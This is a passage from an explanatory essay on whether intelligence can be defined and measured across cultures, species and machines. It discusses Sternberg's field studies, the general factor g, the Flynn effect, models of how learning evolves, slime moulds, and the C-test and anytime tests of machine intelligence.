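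The researchers also tested schoolchildren without market jobs. These children were more accurate than the working children on simple abstract problems, but only 1% solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. They relied on slow written methods and couldn't combine different operations. So an examiner could make either group score higher by choosing which questions to ask.

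This doesn't mean that the two groups were equally intelligent, because Goertzel's definition emphasises dealing with changing contexts and neither group carried its skill over well. Some of the market children also attended school, where they underperform "despite being extraordinarily good at mental math", the economist Abhijit Banerjee says in MIT News' *Study shows kids use different math skills work vs school*. However, *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (Saxe, 1988) reports that Brazilian children who sold sweets on the street and also went to school did use a limited part of their school mathematics when selling.

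### Herbs, hunting and Sternberg's theory

Results like these fit Sternberg's view that the components of intelligence are the same everywhere and only the way people express them varies by culture. For example, a child who learns vocabulary for an exam and a child who learns which plants cure a stomach ache both have to separate relevant from irrelevant information. If he is right, a good test has to cover what people do in daily life.

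Robert Sternberg and his colleagues studied children in a village in western Kenya, where parasitic infections are common and families treat them with herbs. In a study published in 2001, they tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 on their knowledge of these medicines, and also gave them matrix problems, vocabulary tests and school achievement tests. Children who knew more about the herbs did no better on the other tests, and tended to do worse on some, particularly vocabulary and schoolwork. Sternberg's explanation is that some families expected their children to stay in the village and focused on teaching them what they would need there, while others focused on school.

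In 2004, Elena Grigorenko, Sternberg and others reported a study of 261 Yup'ik teenagers in Alaska. Their practical test covered subjects such as hunting, fishing and judging the weather. Village teenagers did better on it than those from a larger town, who did better on vocabulary. The practical scores also helped predict which teenagers other Yup'ik people considered skilled.

These two studies are suggestive but far from conclusive. In a sample of 85, a correlation of −0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.48 to −0.09. The same group of researchers ran both studies, and independent replication is difficult because a practical test made for one community can't simply be repeated in another. In 2003, Gottfredson published a long critique of the evidence for practical intelligence in general.

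The studies also measured what the children knew rather than how well they learned. A child whose grandmother is a healer will know more about herbs than a quicker child whose grandmother isn't. Legg and Hutter saw the same problem with counting "knowledge possessed" as intelligence. If Sternberg is right about universal components, children who learn about herbs quickly should also learn new words quickly when given equal teaching in both. The Kenyan study didn't equalise the teaching, so it couldn't test this.

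### A general factor outside the West

Other researchers looked for universality in test scores. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham tested whether g, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, is a product of Western culture. They reasoned that if it were, it should be weak or absent in countries that were neither Western nor industrialised. They collected existing data from such countries and registered their method in advance so that they couldn't adjust it after seeing the results.

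They found 97 usable samples, with somewhat over 50,000 people in total. As Warne recounts in RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), 71 of the samples had a single general factor. The other 26 had several factors, but in 23 of them those factors were correlated in a way that produced a general factor at the next level, so 94 of the 97 samples had a general factor. Some of the data came from Sternberg and other researchers who doubted that g was so important, so they are unlikely to have picked their tests to produce it. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* adds a separate sample of 217 adults in Ecuador who took eleven tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

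The samples varied a good deal in quality. Excerpts from the paper, posted with Warne's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), show that half the samples had 170 people or fewer and nearly two thirds consisted mainly of children and teenagers. One sample had an extremely strong general factor, but it came from only four tests, three of which were written tests of verbal skills. A general factor can summarise only the tests that researchers include, and few batteries include anything like the Kenyan herb test.

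Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that mental abilities correlate with one another only in the West. Warne's conclusion is close to Sternberg's, though the two disagree about much else. Warne accepts that intelligence may take different forms in different cultures, but believes that g underlies them. He and Burningham are less patient with studies of what people in various cultures call intelligent. In their view, such beliefs are no better evidence about intelligence than a widespread belief in elves is evidence for elves. By that standard, the Kpelle farmers' remark about the fool is evidence of what they admired, not of how able they were. The remark is still useful to an examiner, who needs to know what the test-taker is trying to do.

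Warne and Burningham state that their study provides no evidence about the relative ability of different societies. Others have compared societies by estimating the average IQ of each country. Warne (2022), in *National Mean IQ Estimates*, describes the controversy over these estimates, which has lasted since the first ones came out in 2002. Some researchers relate the averages to measures of health and wealth, and others consider them worthless.

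### The toboggan question

To compare averages, researchers need measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal ability in different groups have the same expected score. A single question can break it. Suppose a test in a snowy northern town and a warm southern one includes an analogy about a toboggan. The table gives the chance of a correct answer:

| Ability | Ordinary question, either town | Toboggan question, north | Toboggan question, south |
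|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Each town has equal numbers of children at each level, so the towns don't differ in ability. If 5 of the 20 questions are like the toboggan question, northern children average 12 correct answers and southern children 11. With a standard deviation of 4 answers, that gap equals almost 4 IQ points. If the southern children were slightly more able, the same questions could hide that difference.

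The toboggan question is biased, but it separates able children from less able ones equally well in both towns. In each column, the chance of success rises by 40 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. Correlations within each town are therefore much the same, and a researcher would find the same general factor in both. Subtracting ten points from everyone's score in one group changes that group's average but none of its correlations. So finding a general factor in 94 of 97 samples doesn't make the samples' averages comparable.

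Researchers can find biased questions by comparing children from the two towns who have the same score on the rest of the test. If the southern children still do worse on the toboggan question, it probably favours the north. But this works only if most of the other questions are fair. If all 20 questions were like the toboggan one, the southern average would fall to 8, a gap of 15 IQ points. Yet northern and southern children with the same score on the rest of the test would do equally well on each question, so the check would find no bias. Researchers therefore need an independent reason to trust at least a few of the questions.

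Translating the words or replacing a toboggan with a raft may not be enough, since the experiments with photographs and bears suggest that a test's format and conventions can also be unfamiliar. In *Situating the experiment in cross cultural research*, Scribner (1976) observes that psychologists had given up the idea of taking an experiment abroad unchanged. She cites Glick's view that the aim is to test people in comparable ways rather than identical ones. That is sensible, but the comparison then depends on a judgement about which versions are comparable.

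### Grandparents and grandchildren

The same difficulty arises within a single country over time. IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. His most striking figures came from the Netherlands, where the army gave young men the same matrix test for decades. Their average rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. On the 1982 scale, the average conscript of 1952 would have scored 80, lower than about 91% of the young men tested in 1982.

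The trend is far better replicated than any of the cross-cultural studies. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined the results of nearly four million people and found an average gain of just under 3 points a decade, although scores have since levelled off or fallen in some countries. Flynn didn't believe the Dutch had become so much more intelligent in thirty years, and genes couldn't have changed that fast.

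Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, which the tests reward. In his view, the earlier generation had applied its intelligence to other things. As with the knife and the orange, an American in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The expected answer is that both are mammals.

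In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reported that measurement invariance between earlier and later generations failed in five sets of data. People of equal general ability from different decades did not have the same expected scores on the separate tests, so the gains can't simply be a rise in the general factor. Part of the rise could still be real, since better health and longer schooling may well have improved people's reasoning. But if two generations in the same country can differ by 20 points without a comparable difference in intelligence, a gap between two cultures could arise in the same way, though showing that a particular gap did would require separate evidence.

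### Judging people at home

One solution is to judge people by how well they do in their own environment. Goertzel's pragmatic measure allows this, because the examiner can give more weight to herbs and fishing in the Kenyan village and to exams in Aberdeen. This is enough for many purposes. For example, a Kenyan clinic choosing whom to train as a healer only needs to compare local candidates.

Ranking people within their own group leaves no common scale for comparing different groups. A girl in the top tenth of her village at healing and a boy in the top tenth of his city at exams have the same rank, but each rank is relative to a different group. The average member of each group is in the middle by definition, so these ranks can't show whether one group is more able than the other.

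Local success also isn't quite the same as intelligence. People inherit routines from their elders, much as Goertzel's cockroach in the valley inherited its rule, and someone who follows good customs may do well without working anything out. It would be better to change the problem and see who learns. But the Kpelle experiments show that even how people learn depends on the task. Cole and Scribner describe children who had to learn which four of eight cards were "correct". The rule might be that all the red cards were correct. Children of six to eight without schooling memorised the four cards, which is efficient with so few, while older children looked for the rule. When the examples rarely repeated, so that memorising didn't help, young children without schooling also found the rule.

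Some comparisons come out the same whatever weight the examiner gives each kind of problem. Suppose Ben scores 0.2 on market problems and 0.8 on school problems, while Carla scores 0.5 and 0.9. Carla is ahead under any weights because she scores higher on both. But if Ana scores 0.9 on market problems and 0.3 on school problems, she is ahead of Ben only if market problems have more than about 42% of the weight. To find comparisons that don't depend on the weights, an examiner has to give everyone problems from both environments, as Banerjee and colleagues did in India. Their two groups, like Ana and Ben, each did better on one kind of problem.

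## Does the definition fit living things, and can species be compared on one scale?

Intelligence is much harder to compare between a pigeon and an octopus than between a Kpelle farmer and a Scottish schoolchild, who at least have the same kind of eyes, hands and brain. Goertzel's definition should still cover both animals, since it requires only an agent, an environment and something to achieve. If the definition describes something real in nature, evolution should have produced more intelligence where environments are unpredictable in detail but predictable in pattern.

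### When learning pays

Biologists have worked on part of this question to find out why animals learn at all. Learning takes time and energy, and a learner makes mistakes. An animal that hatches knowing what to eat doesn't have to risk tasting something poisonous.

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens distinguished change between generations from change within one animal's lifetime. According to Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), he concluded that learning has an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

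A simplified version of the model shows why. An animal lives for ten days, and each day there is food at site A or site B. One type of animal hatches with the rule "always go to A". The other picks a site at random on its first day, and after that goes wherever the food was the day before. The food may start at A in every generation, or it may start at either site with equal probability. After the first day it may stay where it is, or it may turn up at either site at random. The expected number of days with food is:

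| Where the food starts | What it does afterwards | Inborn rule | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | Stays put | 10 | 9.5 |
| Always at A | Moves at random | 5.5 | 5 |
| At either site | Stays put | 5 | 9.5 |
| At either site | Moves at random | 5 | 5 |

The learner wins only when the food can start at either site and then stays put. If the food is always at A, the learner spends half a day, on average, finding out what the other animal already knows. If the food moves at random, yesterday's location doesn't help predict today's. The tie in the last row would be a loss for the learner, because it also has to feed the nervous tissue it learns with.

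An environment can change and still be regular. If the food switched sites every day, an animal could do well by always going where the food hadn't been the day before. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of inborn knowledge in young animals, mentions that some foraging birds prefer to move on after finding food instead of returning to the same place. Moving on makes sense when a bird has just emptied a flower.

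Stephens's result resembles Goertzel's condition, but in his model the environment is uncertain mainly from one lifetime to the next. Once a learner has found the food, nothing important changes, whereas someone crossing a city has to keep learning. Later work often keeps Stephens's assumption. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals live for 500 time steps and do all their learning at the start, because the environment then stays the same until they die.

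Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, get closer to the city street by leaving out change between generations. The animal in their model faces a large set of challenges, such as different predators and foods, and has a limited number of memory slots. A slot can hold an inborn response, which is always right, or stay free for responses the animal learns and later forgets. The animal meets only a few challenges at a time, and every so often a new batch replaces them.

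Suppose an animal has 20 slots for responses and there are 1,000 challenges, which come in batches of ten. An inborn response always works, a learned one works 90% of the time, and a guess works half the time. If all 20 slots hold inborn responses, the animal has an answer to 2% of the challenges and guesses at the rest, so it succeeds 51% of the time. If all the slots are free for learning, there is an 88% chance that the animal has met the present challenge within its last 20 encounters and still remembers it. It then succeeds about 85% of the time for as long as the batch lasts. But if there were only 20 challenges in total, an animal with 20 inborn responses would always succeed.

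Learning can therefore be useful in a world that is the same for every generation, as long as the world contains more than an animal can be born knowing. This fits Goertzel's later wording, which requires complex environments but doesn't explicitly require unpredictable ones. It also gives some support to Pei Wang's decision to make scarce resources part of his definition, because an animal with 1,000 slots wouldn't need to learn.

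In *Complexity and the Function of the Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity, meaning variety in the conditions it may meet. Variety favours a flexible response only if it affects conditions that matter to the animal, and if the link between those conditions and what the animal can sense stays fairly stable. For example, some water fleas grow protective spines when they detect chemicals that predators release. If these chemicals were just as common in ponds without predators, a flea would do better to grow spines always or never.

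Godfrey-Smith's thesis explains what cognition is for, but it doesn't predict that a complex environment will produce cognition. A tortoise meets many kinds of predator and defends itself against most of them with its shell. This is the cockroach objection again, and it means that we can't infer an animal's intelligence from the complexity of its surroundings.

### Breeding flies that learn

Evidence from real animals is harder to get than a model. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that comparing living species requires assumptions about a past that is often unknowable. Experimenters can get round this problem with fruit flies, which can produce a new generation in about two weeks, by controlling the conditions in which earlier generations live. A second problem is that "change" has different meanings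 in different models.

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected flies for learning over 51 generations. They offered the flies two materials to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both materials without quinine, and they bred from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which material had been bitter therefore left more offspring, and the populations evolved better learning and memory.

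This established that selection can improve learning, but not under what conditions it will. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, complained that biologists had few hard facts about how learning evolves. Aimee Dunlap's doctoral thesis describes the experiment behind the paper (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*). Over 30 generations of flies, she varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how fixed the best action was.

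Whether a fly benefits from learning where to lay its eggs depends on how often the same place is better and how reliable the fly's experience is. If one place is better in 70% of generations, a fly that always lays there is right 70% of the time. A fly that follows its experience does better if experience points to the better place 90% of the time. But if the same place is better in 95% of generations, a fly that always lays there does better than one that follows experience that is only 90% reliable. Dunlap found that these two factors together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as this reasoning predicts.

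A second experiment tested which signals flies would evolve to learn about. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) exposed flies to environments where smells, colours, both or neither were reliable signals. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned about smells better than colours, while those from environments with reliable colours learned about colours better than smells. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis's news site (UMSL, 2014) that what matters in the model is how reliably a stimulus, an action and a consequence go together.

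These experiments are the most direct evidence that learning evolves in response to patterns an animal can use. They give less support to the idea that evolution tends towards general intelligence, because the flies became better at learning about one kind of signal. Rats have a similar bias. They easily connect an upset stomach with something they tasted, but hardly ever with a light or a sound. Specialised learning is enough if the useful patterns are always of the same kind.

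### Can evolution prepare an animal for something new?

General intelligence is supposed to handle problems that no member of the species has met before, and such an ability is hard to explain by evolution. Natural selection builds a complex trait by favouring it over many generations, so whatever makes the trait useful has to keep recurring, but a truly new problem has never occurred before. In 2002 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, asked how selection could produce a capacity for exploiting unique situations.

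In 2004, the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence began as a specialised adaptation for solving new problems. He thought our ancestors' world was mostly stable, with occasional emergencies such as a brush fire started by lightning near the camp, a drought that wiped out the usual foods, or a flood that cut someone off from the band. Each emergency was different, but he argued that together they were frequent and dangerous enough to favour people who could think their way out. Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald (2005) instead called general intelligence a general-purpose adaptation to novelty and unpredictability. They argued that an adaptation does not need recurring features of the environment, as long as it produces good results often enough.

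Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that both theories depend on recurrence, although their proponents claim otherwise, because problems that happen "frequently enough" are recurring problems. Kanazawa had written that a fire started by lightning is guaranteed to be a one-off, because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer says that by this reasoning, an apple falling in Yorkshire and another falling in London would be unrelated novel events, and Newton would have had no law to discover.

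In his own account, every problem combines details that are new with relations that are old. He writes this as E = I + n, where E is the event or problem, I is the part that stays the same across generations and n is the new detail. (It is a shorthand, and he doesn't calculate anything with it.) The details differ every time, so over many generations selection can't respond to them. It can respond to what remains, and he names three relations that are present in almost every problem:

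- similarity, since this fire will behave much like other fires;
- covariation, since fires tend to follow lightning;
- causality, since throwing dirt or water on a small fire puts it out.

Koenigshofer concludes that general intelligence is a collection of specialised mechanisms, each built around one of these relations. The mechanisms look general because the relations are everywhere. Cosmides and Tooby had also proposed specialised mechanisms, but theirs dealt with particular matters such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats.

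Chiappe and MacDonald emphasised the unstable climate of the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages in which humans evolved. Koenigshofer answers that only passing details were unpredictable, never "the predictable relational invariants". This closely resembles Goertzel's requirement that an environment be unpredictable in detail but predictable in pattern. Koenigshofer reached this view independently, starting from a question about natural selection that Goertzel's definition doesn't address.

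Goertzel's patterns include any regularity an agent can find, down to the timing of one set of traffic lights, while Koenigshofer's have to last long enough to shape genes. Lasting patterns can help an agent find temporary ones. A pedestrian who already expects causes to have effects can use that expectation to work out the lights. Even the successful learner in the table inherits a constant tendency to look for food where it was yesterday. That tendency would become useless if food no longer stayed in the same place for a lifetime.

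Koenigshofer is right about Kanazawa's wording but perhaps too hard on the idea. A category can recur even if none of its members does. The human immune system makes antibodies against viruses that no ancestor ever caught, by producing an enormous variety and multiplying whichever ones fit. Those ancestors did, however, repeatedly encounter new germs. Koenigshofer could answer that antibodies work only because germs have something in common, such as surfaces that a protein can stick to. Both sides would then accept that something recurs, and would mostly disagree about whether to call it novelty or structure.

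A bigger gap in his theory is that the presence of causality can't explain why people reason about it so much better than goldfish do, since causes have effects for both. The explanation has to be something that differs between species, such as how varied their food is, how long they live or how large a brain they can get enough food to support. The models of learning deal with such factors, though none described here comes near to modelling human reasoning.

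### Macphail's challenge

We can explain why species differ in intelligence only if they do differ. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed the evidence on learning in fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that it didn't establish any difference in intelligence among them. He made an exception only for humans, because of language.

Macphail argued that an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. It may not see the shapes clearly, or its feet may be poorly suited to pressing the lever. It may also be less hungry or more frightened than the animal it is being compared with. Researchers have to rule out all such explanations before they can attribute a failure to a lack of intelligence.

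In reversal learning experiments, the experimenter hides food behind a red door until the animal learns to choose it, then moves the food to the blue door, then back again. Rats get quicker with each reversal, as if they had learned that the rule tends to flip. Early experiments with fish found no such improvement, which looked like a real difference in intelligence. Later experiments under different conditions did find improvement in goldfish.

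Macphail's position may be impossible to refute even if it is wrong, because a sceptic can always suggest another explanation, however many a researcher rules out. "No difference" is also a strange starting assumption when some vertebrate brains weigh thousands of times as much as others. As a practical compromise, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman had suggested varying the hunger, the reward and the stimuli over a wide range. If a species fails at every level of hunger, for example, hunger is probably not the reason.

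Goertzel, like Legg and Hutter, might not want to rule out the effects of poor eyesight. All three judge an agent by its results, so an animal that doesn't reach the food because it can't see the door has still failed. A psychologist who wants to separate cognitive ability from eyesight is measuring something narrower than success in an environment.

### A test of self-control in 36 species

In a study published in 2014, Evan MacLean and a large team gave the same two tests of self-control to 567 animals of 36 species, from sparrows to elephants.

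In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched a person move it to another. To succeed, it had to search the new container rather than the old one.

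Species with larger brains did better on the whole, and great apes were among the best. Absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with a more varied diet scored higher, but those living in larger groups did not. The diet finding fits Godfrey-Smith's thesis, since an animal that eats many different things has more kinds of problems to solve.

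Follow-up studies raised the kind of doubts Macphail had in mind. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues suspected that birds did badly on the container task because they weren't used to following human hands. New Caledonian crows they trained to track food moved by a person were more likely to pass than crows that had practised a different task. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported that ravens chose correctly on every trial of the cylinder task, matching chimpanzees, whose brains are roughly 25 times as large. Guppies, with far smaller brains, got 58% right in a version for fish, doing as well as many birds and mammals. Pheasants did better if they had previous experience with transparent objects.

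So the task measures both self-control and knowledge about hands and transparent plastic, and nobody knows how much each affects the scores. The toboggan question has the same fault, but here the groups being compared also have different bodies. The relation with brain size may still hold on average, but the scores are much less reliable for deciding which of two species has more self-control, let alone more intelligence.

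### Looking for g in mice and chimpanzees

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing animals of the same species. If mice that are quick at one task are usually quick at others, there may be a general factor in mice, as there is in people. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a water maze and a test of telling smells apart. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in the mice's performance.

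Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this and similar work in 2017. They concluded that general intelligence is probably not unique to humans, and that the best evidence came from rodents and primates. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees found no general factor, but another, of 99 chimpanzees given much the same tests, found one and estimated that genes explained about half of the variation in it.

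The review also covered differences between species. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) searched the scientific literature for reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving others. After adjusting for how much each species had been studied, they found that one factor explained about 65% of the variation between species. Species that scored high on this factor also tended to do well in laboratory tests.

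In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' article, David Shuker and four co-authors objected that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of any animal, so it can't reveal how an animal's mind works or evolved. Jensen had said something similar about g in people.

A factor that describes differences within a species also need not describe differences between species. Mice might differ from one another mainly in attention, but from monkeys mainly in memory or eyesight. In that case, finding a general factor in each species would not put the two on a common scale.

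Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) argued that the method behind many of these studies can mislead. They combined 555 of the underlying correlations from animal studies and found an average of 0.185, with a margin of error from 0.087 to 0.287, compared with an average of 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

That seems hard to square with the 38% in Matzel's mice, since g accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in people. The number of tests explains most of it. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first factor in the simplest kind of analysis accounts for a share of

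(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With five uncorrelated tests, the first factor's share of the variance is already 20%, and chance would make it somewhat higher in a small sample. A share of 38% needs an average correlation of only about 0.22. Five tests that correlate as strongly as human ones would give nearly 60%. Percentages from batteries of different lengths therefore don't show whether mice have as strong a general factor as people.

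But noisy tests also lower correlations, as they may have done in the Lohhausen experiment. In 2018 Maxime Cauchoix and colleagues used data on 25 species to measure how consistently individual animals perform. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.28, far below the 0.95 of a good IQ test. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.74 would appear as 0.185.

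Noise in the tests could be hiding a strong general factor in animals, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Motivation could also produce positive correlations, because a hungry mouse tries harder at every task that is rewarded with food. Longer and more repeatable tests would help more than further factor analyses of the existing tests.

### Quick learners and slow learners

Comparing species by how fast they learn, as Wang's approach might suggest, has a different problem, because the best response to a failure depends on its cause. A bird should abandon a feeder that has run out for good, but not one that gives food on four days out of five and happens to be empty today. *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion* models this distinction in grackles, birds that have spread through North American cities. One number in the model sets how often the best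 behaviour changes, and another sets how often the best behaviour fails through bad luck.

Laboratory reversal tests suit a bird that gives up quickly, while tests with unreliable rewards suit one that persists. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* argues that species may share the same learning mechanisms but differ in how quickly they form and lose associations. Different speeds can suit different ways of life. A species' rank would then depend on which environments the examiner chose, much as it does with Goertzel's pragmatic measure.

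An experimenter could still test two species in both situations, using signals that each could perceive and rewards that each wanted. But unless one species did better in both, someone would have to choose how much weight to give each situation before ranking them, as with the market children and schoolchildren in India.

### Problem-solving without a brain

The definitions of Goertzel and of Legg and Hutter don't mention brains. *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould, has no neurons. It is a single cell that can spread over many centimetres. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a small maze and put food at two points joined by four possible routes. Within hours the slime mould had withdrawn from the dead ends and the longer routes, leaving a thick tube along the shortest path or one close to it in length.

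Fluid streams back and forth through the slime mould's tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid widen and those that carry less shrink, which favours short routes. The same process produced a more famous result in 2010, when Atsushi Tero and colleagues laid out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo. The slime mould linked them with a network about as efficient and as resistant to breaks as the real railway.

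These feats solve problems that don't change, so they are weak evidence of how an organism copes with unpredictable environments. Other experiments come closer to testing that. As a slime mould moves, it leaves a trail of slime that it later avoids, so the trail works as a memory outside the body. Chris Reid and colleagues (2012) put slime moulds in a U-shaped trap with sugar on the other side, and 96% of them reached the sugar. Only 33% did when the researchers had covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, which made the trail useless.

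Slime moulds also show evidence of simple learning. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge treated with quinine or caffeine to get food. The moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed almost as quickly as moulds on an untreated bridge. Those that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, so they hadn't just become less sensitive to everything. In another 2016 study, slime moulds compared two paths with scattered food and tended to settle on the richer one, even when the food was placed at random.

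By Goertzel's definition, a slime mould has a little intelligence, because it can use a few simple patterns in surroundings that it can't predict in detail.

In a 2022 article, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin proposes extending the idea to any system, judging each by how well it solves problems in its own space. For a rat, that is the ordinary space it walks through. For a group of cells, it may be the set of shapes a body could take, or the ways its genes could be switched on and off. The examiner finds out what state the system tends to reach, then blocks the usual route and sees whether it finds another.

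In 2012, Levin and his colleagues reported that tadpoles whose eyes and jaws were in the wrong places often grew into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths until they were about where they should be. In another experiment, they kept flatworms in barium chloride, which destroyed their heads. The worms grew new heads that tolerated the chemical, and the activity of a fairly small number of genes had changed. Flatworms are unlikely to have encountered barium at such concentrations before, so this looks like a solution to a new problem.

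Many scientists would say that the word "intelligence" no longer means much if it covers all this. In LibreTexts' *Cognition, Intelligence, and Language as Psychological Adaptations*, Koenigshofer claims "unanimous agreement" that intelligence is a property of brain processes. He says plants have none and don't need it, because they hardly have to move. The agreement is clearly not unanimous, but he is describing what most people mean by the word. Hochberg's *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024) instead treats intelligence as a property of every system, including purely physical ones, though he adds that natural physical systems don't make goals or choose among alternative paths.

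The objection is strong because an observer can always choose a goal after seeing what a system does. If two glass plates are joined by a few pins and dipped in soapy water, the film that forms between them connects the pins in a short network. Someone could describe the film as solving a routing problem. The signal-scrambling device scored high on Goertzel's 1993 formula in the same way, because its goal was chosen to fit whatever it did. Levin answers that calling something a goal has to help an experimenter predict or control the system, and that the experimenter can only find out whether it does by interfering with the system.

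Interfering with a system isn't quite enough of a test, since a soap film also springs back after a gentle poke. A stricter test is whether the system does better because of what has happened to it. A soap film will be no better at forming its second network than its first, but the slime mould did get better at crossing the quinine bridge. An experimenter could test flatworms this way by exposing them to barium twice, or to a second poison. This would separate systems that learn from those that only settle into a stable state. It still wouldn't put a flatworm and a crow on one scale, because someone would have to decide how growing a barium-resistant head compares with getting food out of a transparent tube.

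## Can the definition be turned into a working test?

Measuring a crow, a person and a program on one scale requires choosing the problems and deciding how hard each one is. Since the late 1990s, a few computer scientists have tried to have a computer do both. It generates the problems by a fixed rule and rates their difficulty by program length, so that, at least in principle, neither step depends on an examiner's taste.

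### Puzzles graded by program length

José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which he first described in 1998 with a colleague, consists of letter series much like those in an IQ test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

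The series of complexity 9 advances three letters at a time. The one of complexity 12 alternates between two series: a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The rule for the last one is much harder to spot.

The grades can't be ordinary Kolmogorov complexities, because no program can compute those. Hernández-Orallo used a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x },

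where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. This makes the measure computable. Once the computer has found a program with a total of 20, any better one must be shorter than 20 bits and finish in fewer than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, so only a finite number of possibilities remain. There are still a great many. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that grading a program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs.

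Another problem was that any letter can continue a series under some rule. Hernández-Orallo therefore used only series in which one rule explained every letter and no rival rule of similar complexity did. This also helps with the choice of reference machine, because a rival rule that is much longer on one machine will usually be longer on another.

People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. Sanghi and Dowe's small program later did reasonably well on IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the C-test probably captured only part of intelligence. Legg and Veness add that the test leaves out exploration, because the solver's actions don't change the letters.

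### The anytime test

Legg and Hutter's measure includes exploration, but nobody can administer it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that a test would work badly if it drew a few environments at random using the measure's weights and stopped each one after a set number of cycles. They estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, so the same trivial ones would keep coming up. Many would also be useless for comparing agents, such as one that always gives the same reward.

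Choosing only long programs wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose an environment has a very difficult part that an agent can reach only by an exact sequence of 20 actions, with two choices at each step. An agent that chooses actions at random has about one chance in a million of finding it, so the environment looks easy to nearly every agent.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore restrict the environments. At every point, the agent must be able to affect its rewards, which rules out positions where every move leads to the same result. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. The complexity grade includes the environment's response time, so that the agent doesn't have to wait hours for a reply.

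The test then adapts to the agent:

1. Start at complexity 1 with a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment of about that complexity that the agent hasn't met before.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, R.
4. Change the complexity from ξ to ξ + ξR/2, and make the time limit half as long again.
5. Repeat until the examiner stops the test. The score is the average of all the values of R.

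At complexity 10, an agent that averages 0.4 moves up to 12, and one that averages −0.4 drops to 8. The time limit starts at a microsecond, too short for a person to do anything, but it grows quickly. The 36th environment is the first to last more than a second, and the 35 before it take less than three seconds altogether. The examiner can stop the test at any time, hence its name, and a longer test should give a better estimate.

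Some of the rules are meant to prevent cheating. An agent could act at random and stop as soon as luck had put it ahead, so if it makes its last move halfway through the time, the examiner counts only the first half of its moves. An agent could also fail on purpose to get easier problems, but the complexity falls in proportion to its negative rewards, and those lower its score.

All this makes the score hard to interpret. If an agent's level stops rising, its gains and losses must roughly cancel from then on, so its average drifts down to near zero. A person who levelled off at complexity 60 and a rat that levelled off at 10 could end up with similar scores. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect intelligent agents to keep earning something, because very complex environments contain simple patterns, but they admit that this has not been confirmed for their measure of complexity. The level an agent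 reaches looks more informative than its average, yet they treat it only as extra information.

### Random programs as environments

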